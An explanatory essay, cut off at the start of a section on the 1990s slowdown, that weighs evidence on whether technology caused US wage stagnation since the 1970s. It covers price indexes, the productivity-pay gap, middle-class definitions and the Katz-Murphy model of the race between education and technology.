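# Technology and stagnant wages since the 1970s: the case for and against blaming automation

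## What is being explained when technology is blamed for stagnant wages?

Since the 1970s, the pay of most American workers has grown far more slowly than the value of what they produce in an hour. Over the same period, pay grew faster for the best-paid workers than for the rest, and many middle-wage office and factory jobs became scarcer. Economists, presidents and journalists have often attributed all of this to technology, especially computers, which took over some workers' tasks and made other workers more productive. Other economists blame trade, weaker unions, lower minimum wages or the power of employers, and some doubt that living standards stagnated at all. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

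The phrase "stagnant wages" covers several measurements that moved at different times, and what caused one did not necessarily cause the others.

### The measures

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real wage | Hourly pay adjusted for inflation, so that it measures what an hour's work can buy | Pay rises from $20 to $21 while prices rise 8 percent: the real wage falls by almost 3 percent |
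| Compensation | Wages plus benefits such as employer-paid health insurance and pensions | A $25 wage plus $10 an hour in benefits makes $35 |
| Net productivity | Output per hour worked, after subtracting the wear and tear of capital | An hour's work in a bakery adds $60 of value and wears out $8 of oven: $52 |
| College premium | The percentage by which graduates out-earn comparable workers who stopped at high school | $30 an hour against $20: 50 percent |
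| 90/50 gap | Pay at the 90th percentile divided by median pay | $60 against $25: 2.4 |
| 50/10 gap | Median pay divided by pay at the 10th percentile | $25 against $12.50: 2 |
| Labour share | The part of national or industry income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital | $60 of every $100 of income: 60 percent |

A worker at the 90th percentile earns more than 90 percent of workers, and the median worker stands exactly in the middle.

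How stagnant pay looks depends on how it is measured. *Improving Skills and Incomes* (1995), a chapter of the Council of Economic Advisers' *Economic Report of the President*, reviews the main choices. Benefits grew faster than wages after 1973, largely because health care became more expensive, so total compensation rose faster than wages. High earners pulled the mean wage up faster than the median. The consumer price index may also overstate the rise in the cost of living and so understate the growth of real pay, though economists still argue about how much. But pay grew more slowly after 1973 than before on every standard measure the council looked at.

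### Pay and productivity since 1948

The best-known chart of the problem comes from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group with close ties to the labour movement, which first drew attention to the gap between productivity and pay in 1994. *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026) plots two indexes that both start at 100 in the first quarter of 1948. One tracks net productivity in the whole economy, including farms and government. The other tracks the average hourly compensation, after inflation, of production and nonsupervisory workers in the private sector. The institute uses these workers, who make up roughly 80 percent of the private workforce, to represent the "typical" worker because they don't include executives.

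| Quarter | Net productivity | Typical pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 Q1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1960 Q2 | 145.9 | 145.6 |
| 1973 Q1 | 214.8 | 193.8 |
| 1978 Q4 | 224.0 | 195.4 |
| 1979 Q4 | 216.8 | 190.7 |
| 1990 Q4 | 237.7 | 183.8 |
| 1998 Q4 | 270.9 | 195.8 |
| 2026 Q1 | 418.8 | 254.9 |

From the end of 1979 to the start of 2026, productivity rose by 93 percent and typical pay by 34 percent. The difference between those two growth rates is the productivity-pay gap. The institute dates the split to the late 1970s, but in its own data the two indexes ran level only until about 1960, and productivity was already 11 percent ahead by early 1973.

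Pay peaked at the end of 1978, then fell by 6 percent over the next twelve years. It did not pass the old peak until the last quarter of 1998, when productivity had risen 21 percent. "Stagnant" is a fair description of those two decades, if anything too mild. It fits the later years less well, since nearly all of the 34 percent rise came after 1998. A newer release of the same series, the Economic Policy Institute's *The widening productivity-pay gap*, runs to the third quarter of 2026, when productivity stood at 424.8 and pay at 253.8.

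### Four separate facts

People who talk about stagnant wages usually have one or more of four things in mind.

Growth in the average pay of all workers, executives included, slowed after 1973. The Council of Economic Advisers calculated that average real compensation grew by 3.0 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 0.7 percent a year over the next twenty years, alongside a similar slowdown in productivity growth. Had the earlier rate continued, the average full-time worker would have received $62,400 in 1993 instead of $40,000. These averages don't depend on how pay was divided among workers, so inequality can't explain the slowdown. Of the facts to be explained, this one is the hardest to blame on machines, since better machines ought to raise output per hour.

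The gap between the two indexes in the table shows how far typical pay lagged behind productivity. It can open whether productivity grows quickly or slowly, and it hardly widened between early 1973 and late 1979, when productivity barely moved and typical pay fell slightly. Typical workers in those years suffered mostly from the general slowdown. After that, productivity started growing again, but typical pay did not. The Economic Policy Institute traces the missing income to the salaries of highly paid corporate and professional employees and to owners' profits. The shift towards profits lowers the labour share. In the first quarter of 2026 that share was 54.1 percent in American business outside farming, the lowest since measurement began in 1947, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job-search company.

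Pay gaps between workers widened. The council found that among men working full time, real hourly pay between 1973 and 1993 fell by 16 percent at the 10th percentile and 12 percent at the median, but rose by 2 percent at the 90th. The 90/50 gap therefore grew by about 16 percent and the 50/10 gap by about 5 percent. Pay grew more unequal between groups, such as college and high-school graduates, and also among people of the same age, sex and education who worked in the same industry and occupation. The 50/10 gap stopped growing after about 1987, while the 90/50 gap continued to grow.

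Middle-paid jobs became a smaller share of employment. Economists call this job polarization when the shares of high-paid and low-paid jobs both grow. A change in employment shares does not by itself show what any job pays. The Economic Policy Institute's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression* points out that middle-wage occupations have been shrinking since the 1950s, both in decades when median pay rose and in decades when it did not.

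### Relative pay and real pay

Much of the technology explanation began as an account of relative wages, meaning one group's pay compared with another's. The theory, called skill-biased technical change, was that new technology raises demand for more educated workers relative to less educated ones. Readers, and sometimes the economists themselves, then took it as an explanation of why real wages, meaning pay adjusted for prices, stagnated.

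The council's figures for American men show why this does not follow. In 1973, the average male high-school graduate earned $14.02 an hour in 1993 dollars, and the average male college graduate earned $19.41, or 38 percent more. By 1993 the two wages had fallen to $11.19 and $17.62, and the gap had grown to 57 percent. Neither percentage is adjusted for age or experience.

Even if technology explains the whole of that increase in the college premium from 38 to 57 percent, that wouldn't explain why both groups' pay fell, because the premium measures only the ratio between their wages. The premium would also have reached 57 percent if high-school pay had stayed at $14.02 and college pay had risen to about $22.08, and neither group would have lost anything. It would have reached the same level if college pay had stayed at $19.41 and high-school pay had dropped to $12.33. Instead, college men's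 pay fell 9 percent and high-school men's fell 20 percent. Explaining those losses requires something more, perhaps slow productivity growth, a falling labour share, or some other effect of technology.

Pay inequality also grew among women between 1973 and 1993, although their real pay rose at every level. Women at the 10th percentile gained 6 percent and women at the 90th gained 24 percent, so the ratio between top and bottom rose by about 17 percent. Among men the ratio rose by 21 percent, and most men's real pay fell. The council attributed much of women's progress to longer work experience and to their entry into better-paid occupations that men had dominated.

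The Congressional Research Service (1994), which does research for members of Congress, asked separately whether foreign trade had lowered the average American wage and whether it had made wages more unequal. The distinction also matters for the technology explanation. Equitable Growth's *New working paper examines the evolution of economic thought* summarises a review in which David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, notes that the pay of workers without degrees fell in ways that the model of a race between education and technology would not predict. Later models, in which machines take tasks away from workers outright, can in principle explain falling real pay too.

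### How technology became the usual explanation

In the mid-1990s the technology explanation became close to official. The Council of Economic Advisers wrote in 1995 that the "sluggish growth of incomes is due to dramatic changes in technology," and added global competition as a second cause. The mechanism it gave was lower relative demand for workers with less education and training. The council therefore used a cause of wider pay gaps to explain slow growth, though the chapter's first paragraph had already linked slow growth in average pay to slow productivity growth.

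The council relied mostly on an inference from supply and demand. The share of the labour force with a college degree rose from 16.4 percent in 1973 to 27 percent in 1993, which should have made graduates cheaper to hire. Their relative pay rose anyway, so demand for them must have grown faster than supply, but this reasoning doesn't measure technology. The council also cited a finding that workers who used computers earned 15 percent more on average, and it noted that the share of workers using a computer on the job rose from 25 to 47 percent between 1984 and 1993. The pay difference could also have arisen if employers gave computers first to people they already paid well. The council warned that much of the research "remains anecdotal or indirect in nature", and it placed some of the blame on unions and the minimum wage.

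The explanation appealed partly because it fit both the textbook labour market and everyday experience of computers, as a writer in *The American Prospect* observed while doubting the evidence for it. It also pointed to a remedy, education and training, that few politicians would oppose. The explanation had supporters on both sides of politics. According to the Economic Policy Institute, which is critical of it, conservatives relied on work by the economists Kevin Murphy and Gary Becker, and the centre-left on work by Lawrence Katz and Murphy and later by Claudia Goldin and Katz. Edward Lazear, who had chaired George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, was still making the case in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2019. Among academics, Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, described it as the usual explanation of the 1980s before setting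 out their objections. Goldin and Katz (2012) still called it a popular explanation.

Barack Obama brought it to a larger audience. In *President Obama Speaks on the Economy* (2011), he told a crowd at a Kansas high school that workers whose jobs a computer or a foreigner could do more cheaply had little leverage to ask for a raise. In *Remarks at the Town Hall Education Arts Recreation Campus* (2013), he dated the break to the late 1970s and named technology first, then offshoring, and only after that the weakening of unions and the minimum wage. He also compared a 90 percent rise in productivity since 1979 with a rise of less than 8 percent in the typical family's income. That comparison mixes measures, because family income depends on how many people in a household work and for how long. Over roughly the same years, the institute's series shows a smaller but still large gap, with net productivity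 up by about 60 percent and typical hourly compensation up by about 17 percent. In his *Farewell Address* (2017), Obama warned that the next wave of disruption would come from automation rather than from overseas.

Popular books did at least as much as the speeches. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both at MIT, wrote *Race Against the Machine* and then *The Second Machine Age* (2014). They called the problem "the great decoupling", which became the title of Bernstein and Raman's (2015) interview with them in the *Harvard Business Review*. In it, Brynjolfsson said that output per person, productivity, employment and median household income had risen together for more than three decades after the Second World War, until median income began to falter in the 1980s. Because the middle class had shrunk in Germany and Sweden as well as in the United States, despite their different social policies,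 he and McAfee inferred that technology was the common cause. They acknowledged that globalization had some effect, and it had also reached all three countries. The phrase did not always refer to the same data. In *MIT Technology Review*, it referred to productivity and total employment, which diverged only from 2000.

By the end of Obama's presidency, officials had become less committed to a single explanation. His Council of Economic Advisers (2016) wrote that the rise in income inequality was "large enough to accommodate many partial explanations". Economists who still considered technology the main cause had also changed their account of how it affects wages. They had first emphasized the race between education and technology, then the automation of routine tasks, and then the balance between the tasks that machines take over and the new ones they create for people.

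Technology is one of many proposed explanations for stagnant wages. Imports and offshoring may have cost factory workers their jobs and their bargaining power. Unions shrank, and Congress let inflation erode the minimum wage. Employers may have gained power to pay workers less than their output is worth, because workers cannot easily leave. Economists at the institute also blame policy choices, including tolerance of high unemployment, tax cuts for top earners, and the deregulation of trucking and airlines. Others point to immigration, slower growth in the number of graduates, or slower productivity growth. Some economists dispute the premise, arguing that a better price index and a full count of benefits would show slow growth in place of much of the stagnation.

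## How far did real pay stagnate and the middle class shrink?

In 2023 American Compass, a conservative research group, wrote that the wages of American workers had risen by only 1 percent in fifty years. Scott Winship of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, wrote *Understanding Trends in Worker Pay over the Past 50 years* (2024) partly to rebut that claim, and put the median worker's increase at 33 percent. Both calculations are correct, but they use different data and price indexes. American Compass adjusted the pay of production and nonsupervisory workers for inflation with the consumer price index, while Winship adjusted the median wage of private employees outside farming with the PCE index. Most of the gap comes from the choice of price index.

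### One wage, two price indexes

The consumer price index (CPI) mainly tracks what households pay out of pocket. The personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index also covers spending on their behalf, such as the medical care that employers and the government pay for. Brookings' *Have workers gotten a raise?* describes this difference in much the same way. The PCE index also accounts more fully for substitution. When beef gets expensive, people buy more chicken, so their cost of living rises by less than the price of their old shopping basket.

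Consumer prices in 2022 were about 6.6 times their 1973 level by the CPI and about 5.2 times by the PCE index. Winship's 33 percent real increase, which uses the PCE index, means the median wage rose to about 6.9 times its 1973 level before adjusting for inflation. At that pace, a wage of $4.00 an hour would have risen to $27.60.

| | Consumer price index | PCE index |
|---|---|---|
| Prices in 2022 as a multiple of 1973 prices | 6.6 | 5.2 |
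| The 1973 wage of $4.00 in 2022 dollars | $26.40 | $20.80 |
| Actual wage in 2022 | $27.60 | $27.60 |
| Real growth over 49 years | about 5 percent | about 33 percent |

The original CPI is less reliable over such a long period. Until 1983 it included house prices and mortgage interest, so it overstated inflation when interest rates soared, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not revise the old figures. The bureau also publishes a research version that applies newer methods to past years. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) uses that version for its pay series, which is partly why the series shows more growth than American Compass found.

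Winship thinks that even the PCE index overstates inflation, by about 0.4 percentage points a year, and has built his own index. In *Don't Choose Your Own Adventure* (2025), an essay for First World Problems, he calculates that the median annual earnings of men who worked all year rose between 1973 and 2023 by 13 percent using the PCE index and 40 percent using his. He also tested his index against surveys that ask people whether they are better off than their parents were at the same age, and it matched their answers more closely than the PCE index did. That test is fairly weak, because people's memories of their parents' finances depend on much more than prices. The 13 percent figure is safer, though it may well be too low.

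### Benefits, and the choice of worker

Counting benefits makes less difference, raising Winship's median from 33 to 40 percent. He argues that employers care only about the total cost of a worker, so a dollar of health insurance is as much pay as a dollar of wages. The survey doesn't record each person's benefits, so for his earnings estimates Winship multiplied everyone's wages by the economy-wide ratio of compensation to wages. This assumes that benefits are as large a share of pay in low-wage jobs as in high-wage ones. He says his earlier tests support this assumption.

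Whether the typical worker is the median worker or a production worker also makes little difference. Winship charted pay for both, and it rose by the same amount from 1973 to 2022. He used a third price measure on that chart, the prices of what American businesses sell, to compare pay with the value of output. Median compensation rose by 50 percent and net productivity by 111 percent.

So even Winship, an optimist about pay, accepts that the typical worker's pay fell well behind productivity, but he denies that average pay did. Average hourly compensation in 2022 was 3.9 times its 1948 level, against 4.1 times for productivity. He argues that the median worker's own productivity grew slowly, but nobody can measure that directly, so he infers it from widening gaps between firms and industries. American Compass replied that his paper supported its argument, since it showed a typical worker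 left behind and stagnating wages for men. That seems fair on the productivity gap, but it doesn't support the 1 percent figure.

The gains were also uneven. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *How should we assess and characterize worker wage growth in recent decades?*, the real median wage grew by 1.7 percent a year in 1996–2002 and 2014–2024, and by zero on average in all the other years since 1979. At those rates, it rose by roughly 30 percent over 45 years. The institute attributes the growth in those two periods to low unemployment.

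The latest figures suggest that the second burst has ended. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), the median full-time worker earned $1,232 a week in the third quarter of 2026, 1.5 percent more than a year earlier, while the CPI rose 3.5 percent. Adjusted for inflation and seasonal variation, the median was only about 1 percent higher than at the start of 2020.

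The median in the same series can rise because low-paid workers lose their jobs. In the second quarter of 2020, real median pay jumped by 7 percent as the number of full-time workers fell by 12.6 million. Low-paid workers lost their jobs in the largest numbers, so the median for those who remained was higher.

### Men and women

Changes in who works have also distorted the long-run comparisons, in opposite directions for men and women. Winship's essay lists the different estimates of the change in median annual earnings between 1973 and 2023 that can be drawn from a single Census Bureau survey. All but the last two rows use the PCE index.

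| Whose median | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone over 14, working or not | −18% | 44 times as high |
| Ages 25 to 54, working or not | −3% | over 8 times as high |
| Ages 25 to 54, with any earnings | +5% | +126% |
| Everyone over 14, with any earnings | +20% | +160% |
| Year-round workers | +13% | +75% |
| Year-round workers, Winship's own price index | +40% | +116% |
| The same, with benefits | +47% | +122% |

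The enormous gains in the top rows mostly reflect housewives taking jobs. Nearly half of women over 14 earned nothing in 1973. Among men, the share without work rose, and if the men who stopped working were mostly low earners, leaving them out raises the median. Winship prefers the figures for year-round workers as a compromise. He points out in *There Are Many Reasons to Cheer Up* (National Review, 2026) that inability to find a job explains only 12 percent of the fall in employment among men aged 25 to 54 between 1967 and 2019. Much more of the fall came from men who said they were ill or disabled. Some of them might have kept working if the jobs open to them had paid better, so the low rows for men can't be dismissed.

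Hourly figures avoid some of these problems. Winship found that, among workers aged 25 to 54, median hourly compensation rose by 68 percent for women and 16 percent for men between 1973 and 2022. Men at the 10th percentile gained 21 percent and men at the 90th gained 48 percent, while the lowest-paid women gained 59 percent. It is hard to call women's pay stagnant, although it started far below men's.

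Men's pay stagnated most clearly in the early decades. The median earnings of year-round male workers hit bottom in 1983, were no higher in 1989 than in 1973, and then grew by 0.4 percent a year. Winship attributes the stagnation partly to the shift from factories to services and partly to the end of "breadwinner rents", his term for extra pay that employers once gave men to support a family. He estimates that median compensation in 1973 was 21 percent higher than productivity growth since 1929 would have implied, so some of the later slowdown was a correction. The breadwinner explanation is a guess about employers' motives that rests mostly on timing, and he concedes that the data do not directly show that men received the excess. His estimate does show how much the apparent stagnation depends on the starting year.

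### Two definitions of the middle class

The debate about the middle class concerns household income, not the number of middle-paid jobs. A secretary married to a surgeon has a middle-paid job but a high household income.

The Pew Research Center's *The State of the American Middle Class* (2024) defines a household as middle class if its income, adjusted for household size, is between two-thirds and twice the national median. For three people in 2022, that meant about $61,000 to $183,000. These thresholds change every year with the median. In *The Middle Class Is Shrinking Because of a Booming Upper-Middle Class*, Rose and Winship (2026) used thresholds that change only with inflation. They defined the "core" middle class as families with incomes 2.5 to 5 times the official poverty guideline, which is $26,650 for a family of three. For that family, the range is roughly $67,000 to $133,000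 in 2024 dollars. Families with 5 to 15 times the guideline count as upper-middle class.

| | Pew | Rose and Winship |
|---|---|---|
| Who is counted | People, by household income | Families, including people living alone |
| Period | 1971 to 2023 | 1979 to 2024 |
| Below the middle | 27% to 30% | 54% to 35% |
| Middle | 61% to 51% | 36% to 31% |
| Above the middle | 11% to 19% | 11% to 35% |

In the last row, Rose and Winship's upper-middle class grew from 10 to 31 percent of families. The rest of that row is the rich, with incomes above about $400,000.

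Both sets of numbers can be right. Imagine a family of three with a real income of $35,000 when the median is $50,000. Pew's floor for the middle class is then $33,300, so the family qualifies. Over the following decades, the median rises by 60 percent to $80,000 and the family's income rises by 50 percent to $52,500. Pew's floor rises with the median to $53,300, so the family, now further behind the median, falls into the lower tier even though it can buy 50 percent more than before. Rose and Winship's lines stay fixed, so the same family moves from their "poor or near poor" group, which ends at about $40,000, into the lower-middle class.

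In Pew's data, median income rose in every tier between 1970 and 2022, by 55 percent in the lower tier, 60 percent in the middle and 78 percent in the upper. Pew's report calls the shrinking of the middle tier partly a sign of economic progress, because the upper tier's share of the population grew more than the lower tier's. The phrase "hollowing out" came largely from politicians and headline writers.

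Rose and Winship object that if everyone's income doubled, Pew's middle class would not grow at all. That's true, but their own measure uses fixed income lines, so almost any growth that reaches most families will eventually move many of them from the lower classes into the upper-middle class. Their chart therefore doesn't show whether growth was fast or slow. In their data, median family income, adjusted for family size, rose by 52 percent in 45 years, or about 0.9 percent a year. People who complain of stagnation are usually comparing that with the much faster growth before 1973.

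Whether the middle class shrank also depends on the income cutoffs used to define it. When Rose and Winship reset their cutoffs to match how Americans described their own class to Gallup in 2024, the middle class grew from 31 to 40 percent of families, and the share below it fell from 66 to 43 percent. Families moved up under every set of cutoffs they tried, but the middle class shrank under only some of them.

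### Smaller families and second earners

Some of the rise in family income comes from smaller families rather than better pay. Average family size fell from 2.7 to 2.3 people between 1979 and 2024, and the share of one-person "families" rose from 27 to 35 percent. Rose and Winship divide income by the square root of family size and then restate it for a family of three, so an income of $80,000 counts as about $69,000 for a family of four and $98,000 for a couple. Median family income rose by 52 percent with this adjustment and 39 percent without it. The adjustment is sensible for measuring living standards, but it means that a couple who have one child fewer count as having a higher income even if their pay is the same.

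The more common objection is that families now need two incomes to live as they once did on one. Rose and Winship reply that hourly pay rose too. Between 1979 and 2023, the median wage of women aged 25 to 54 rose 56 percent when adjusted for inflation with the PCE index, and 83 percent with Winship's index. For men, the figures were 6 and 25 percent. They add that wives of high-earning men increased their work at least as much as other wives, which would be surprising if hardship were pushing women into jobs, and that the decline of marriage held family income down. In his National Review article, Winship accepts that women work more hours but, citing work by the economist Jeremy Horpedahl, attributes most of the effect to their higher hourly pay.

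These replies show that extra hours can't be the whole explanation, but not how much of the 52 percent came from hours. Men's gain of only 6 percent in 44 years is stagnation, which weakens the optimistic reading. On the PCE index, then, families moved up mainly because women worked more and earned more, and because families became smaller.

Rose and Winship also repeated the analysis using only earnings from work, in families whose head was between 25 and 54. The core middle class shrank from 40 to 33 percent, the groups below it shrank from 49 to 32 percent, and the upper-middle class grew from 11 to 33 percent. This rules out pensioners and government payments as the cause. Second earners could still explain some of the change, because a wife's earnings count towards the family's total.

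Other critics asked for wealth data, and in June 2026 Rose and Winship responded with Civitas Outlook's *The Shrinking Middle Class and Booming Upper-Middle Class* (2026), which uses the Federal Reserve's survey of family finances. They set the wealth lines so that each class was the same size in 2022 as in their income data, then applied the same lines back to 1989. Between 1989 and 2022, the share of families below the core middle class fell from 49 to 37 percent, the core shrank from 35 to 31 percent, and the upper-middle class grew from 15 to 28 percent. Leaving out student debt, or looking only at families with heads aged 35 to 54, changed the results little. Median wealth more than doubled. The core and lower groups' combined share of all wealth fell from 24 to 8 percent, partly because they had become a smaller share of families. Rose and Winship accept that inequality rose but regard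 it as a separate matter from living standards.

### What the Congressional Budget Office found

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has more complete income data because it combines surveys, which mostly miss the rich, with tax returns. The CBO's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), which adjusts for inflation with the PCE index, shows that average income before and after taxes grew in every fifth of households between 1979 and 2022. The top fifth's average income before taxes more than doubled. Watson and Kraschel, of the Tax Foundation, report that income after taxes and government benefits rose 65 percent for the middle three fifths and doubled for the bottom fifth. Yet the middle three fifths' share of after-tax income fell by 6 percentage points, and the top 1 percent's share doubled from 7 to 14 percent.

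The CBO and Rose and Winship give fairly close figures for the median household, whose income before tax rose from 1979 to 2021 by 50 percent according to the CBO and 45 percent according to Rose and Winship. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *How the middle class was hollowed out from 1979 to 2022*, reported the same CBO release for *Fortune* as a story of decline by leading with income shares.

Much of the income in these totals is not wages. The CBO's income before taxes includes Social Security, Medicare and investment income as well as pay. At the bottom of the income distribution, government health insurance for the poor and for children was worth 9 percent of a household's other income in 1979 and 48 percent in 2022. Medicaid makes poor families better off, but it doesn't raise their wages, and part of the increase reflects the rising price of medicine. Family income can therefore grow reasonably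 well while an ordinary man's hourly pay rises very little.

### Who lost

Only a few groups are poorer today than their counterparts were in the 1970s. In Rose and Winship's data, real family income fell by 8 percent at the 5th percentile between 1979 and 2024, but rose by 29 percent at the 10th. They expect that the fall would become a gain if reporting were better and benefits such as food stamps were counted, and the CBO's results for the bottom fifth make that plausible.

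The best-known fall in pay is among men who did not finish high school. By the late 2010s their real earnings were about 15 percent below those of such men in 1980. Winship warns against these comparisons because the group has changed. Among people in their late twenties, those without a diploma were roughly the bottom quarter in 1970 and are now the bottom twentieth, so the later group is narrower and more disadvantaged.

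He prefers to track a fixed percentile of the distribution. Among men who worked all year, the 20th percentile earned 35 percent more in 2023 than in 1973 on his price index, or about 9 percent more on the PCE index. On the PCE index, then, low-paid men as a group gained little in half a century rather than losing 15 percent. These gains leave out men who no longer work all year.

Losses were larger and more widespread if measured to an earlier end date. Real earnings of male year-round workers under 35 fell between 1973 and 1989, then rose by about a third by 2023. At the 10th percentile of all workers, the Economic Policy Institute found that real wages fell by 0.6 percent a year outside the two good periods and grew by 2.7 percent a year within them. Its *State of Working America Wages 2024* puts the gain between 2019 and 2024 alone at 15.3 percent. An explanation that blames technology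 for low pay has to account for that recovery as well as the long decline before it.

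## Did technology raise demand for graduates faster than colleges supplied them?

In 1979, American college graduates in the first five years of their careers earned 1.44 times as much as high-school graduates at the same stage. By 1987 they earned 1.82 times as much, even though the supply of graduates had kept growing faster than the supply of other workers. The Council of Economic Advisers reasoned in 1995 that demand for graduates must have grown faster still. The oldest technology explanation of recent wage trends builds on that inference. According to this explanation, new equipment, above all computers, made educated workers more useful, and colleges did not produce enough of them to hold their pay down.

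In 1974, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen proposed the idea of a race between education and technology. *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (Katz and Murphy, 1992) turned it into a model that economists still use. The figures come from that paper.

### The arithmetic of the race

The model has two kinds of worker, graduates and high-school workers. Employers pay each kind what an extra hour of its work adds to output. It follows that

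log (graduate wage ÷ high-school wage) = [D − log (graduates ÷ high-school workers)] ÷ σ

The left side is the logarithm of the ratio of graduates' wages to high-school workers' wages. A ratio of 1.5 means a college premium of 50 percent. D is relative demand for graduates. If it grows by 4 percent a year, employers would want 4 percent more graduates per high-school worker each year at unchanged relative pay. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. If σ is 1.5, employers respond to a 1 percent fall in graduates' relative pay by hiring 1.5 percent more of them per high-school worker. Skill-biased technical change is any technological change that raises D.

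Suppose that σ is 1.5 and demand grows by 4 percent a year, and let only the supply of graduates differ.

| | Supply grows 3% a year | Supply grows 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly change in relative pay | (4 − 3) ÷ 1.5 = +0.67% | (4 − 5) ÷ 1.5 = −0.67% |
| Premium after ten years, starting from 50% | about 60% | about 40% |

Technology advances at the same pace in both columns, but anyone who looked only at the graduate wage premium would conclude that computers were making pay less equal in one country and more equal in the other.

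### What Katz and Murphy estimated

Katz and Murphy used 25 years of Census Bureau surveys covering about 1.4 million workers. They converted all workers into college equivalents and high-school equivalents, counting a worker with some college, for example, as 0.69 of a high-school graduate and 0.29 of a college graduate. Nobody can observe D, the relative demand for college workers, so they assumed it grew at a constant rate. They then estimated that rate together with σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two groups.

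Katz and Murphy (1992) estimated that a 1 percent rise in the relative supply of graduates lowered their relative pay by 0.71 percent, which implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 1.4 between graduates and less-educated workers. Relative demand for graduates grew by roughly 4.5 percent a year, and so did supply on average. But supply grew faster than demand in the 1970s, when the baby boomers finished college, and more slowly in the 1960s and 1980s. Consistent with this, the graduate pay premium fell in the 1970s and rose in the other two decades.

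The two economists described themselves as somewhat skeptical of their estimate of the elasticity, σ, which came from 25 annual observations that were not independent of one another. If σ is 1 or less, steady growth in demand fits the whole period. If σ is 4, supply has much less effect on pay, and demand must have slowed sharply in the 1970s and then accelerated greatly in the 1980s. The answer to whether technology sped up after 1979 therefore depends on a number that can be estimated only loosely from the data. They also built a separate index of demand from the growth of industries and occupations that employ many graduates. It rose by 10.2 percent between 1971 and 1979 and by 9.9 percent between 1979 and 1987, which gives little sign of an acceleration, although they calculated that the index was biased against showing one.

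Some critics deny that pay adjusts in this way at all. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Labor Day 2025 the Great Crash of the Economists* (2025) points out that hardly any employer renegotiates professional salaries when the market for graduates weakens. Employers cut hiring instead. This seems right for people already in a job, and it may be why the premium swung much more for young workers than for older ones in Katz and Murphy's data, since new recruits have to accept whatever the market offers. But the model is about periods of a decade or more, long enough for new recruits to become a large part of the workforce.

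### From rising demand to computers

D is a residual. It contains everything that moved relative pay other than the number of graduates, and calling it technology takes separate evidence.

The most persuasive evidence is Katz and Murphy's finding that graduates' share of employment rose in almost every industry, both over the whole period and during the 1980s, when graduates were becoming more expensive. If demand for graduates had grown only because Americans were buying more banking, which employs many graduates, and fewer cars, graduates' pay would still have risen, but each industry would have responded by employing a smaller share of them. Katz and Murphy also tracked 150 combinations of industry and occupation. Shifts between these categories explained only about a third of the growth in demand, and the rest took place within them.

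Employers everywhere were therefore changing how they worked, and computers were the obvious likely cause. Katz lists the supporting studies in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, a talk to central bankers at Jackson Hole in August 2025. Industries and workplaces that invested more in computers, research and new equipment shifted faster towards educated workers. Case studies of banks, car repair shops, valve makers and steel mills found much the same. Most of this evidence is correlational, and companies with well-educated staff may have bought more computers. Norway provides a better test, because the government extended broadband to different places at different times for reasons that had little to do with local employers. Where broadband arrived, educated workers became more productive and better paid, and the least educated did worse.

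Huben Liu and colleagues used language models to measure how much inventions affected each occupation over almost two centuries, in a paper that Lewis (2025) excerpted in *Real Work* for the journal *National Affairs*. They found that new technology raised demand for occupations that required more education throughout the twentieth century.

The attempt to measure how much computer skills raised pay was less successful. In 1993 the Princeton economist Alan Krueger found that American workers who used a computer on the job earned 10 to 15 percent more than otherwise similar workers who did not. He calculated that the spread of computers could account for a third to a half of the rise in the return to education during the 1980s. Estimates like his were behind much of the confidence in the mid-1990s that technology was raising demand for graduates.

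John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke replied in 1997 with "The Returns to Computer Use Revisited: Have Pencils Changed the Wage Structure Too?" They used large German surveys that recorded many of the tools people used at work. German computer users earned a premium about as large as the American one, but so did people who used calculators, telephones, or pens and pencils, and so did people who worked sitting down. Since using a pencil doesn't plausibly raise a worker's wage, the pencils, like the computers, had probably gone to people who were already well paid. This made it hard to defend Krueger's estimate that computers accounted for a third to a half of the rise in the return to education. The criticism doesn't apply to the evidence from within industries, which doesn't rely on comparing individual users with non-users.

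### Slower colleges or faster computers?

Goldin and Katz, in *The Race between Education and Technology*, applied the same framework to American wages from 1890 to 2005. Demand for educated workers grew strongly throughout. Around 1910, towns began building high schools in large numbers, and the resulting increase in educated workers helped narrow pay gaps between 1915 and 1980. Growth in the supply of college workers then slowed, because people born after 1949 stayed in education only slightly longer than their elders, if at all, and the generations entering the labour market were smaller. Goldin and Katz consider this slowdown a major reason the college premium surged after 1980. They also find that institutions such as unions and wage-setting rules were important at times, especially in the 1940s and late 1970s.

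Comparing the years after 1980 with 1939–79, Katz has since attributed about three quarters of the change in the college wage premium's trend to slower growth in the supply of graduates and one quarter to faster growth in demand for them.

In an invented example of that split, demand for graduates grows by 4 percent a year before 1980 and supply grows by 5 percent. With σ at 1.5, graduates' relative pay falls by 0.67 percent a year. After 1980, demand grows by 4.5 percent and supply by 3.5 percent, so relative pay rises by 0.67 percent a year. Demand growth has risen by half a point and supply growth has fallen by one and a half points, so demand accounts for a quarter of the total swing and supply for three quarters.

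How much of the blame goes to technology then depends on the comparison. If demand for graduates had stopped growing in 1980, their relative pay in this example would have fallen by more than 2 percent a year, so technology is responsible for more than the entire rise. But demand had been growing nearly as fast in the 1950s and 1960s, when typical pay was rising along with productivity. Compared with those decades, technology is responsible for a quarter, and the larger failure was in education. Both comparisons are correct, but the second better explains why things changed when they did. People who blame computers for the change usually have the first in mind.

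The second reading also fits what politicians did. Chalkbeat's *For generations, more schooling meant better jobs* (2026) quotes Bill Clinton's line that "what you earn depends on what you learn" and describes the policies that went with it, such as holding schools accountable for test scores and pushing more students towards college. In the model, increasing the number of graduates also raises the pay of people who never enrol, because high-school workers become scarcer.

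### The slowdown of the 1990s

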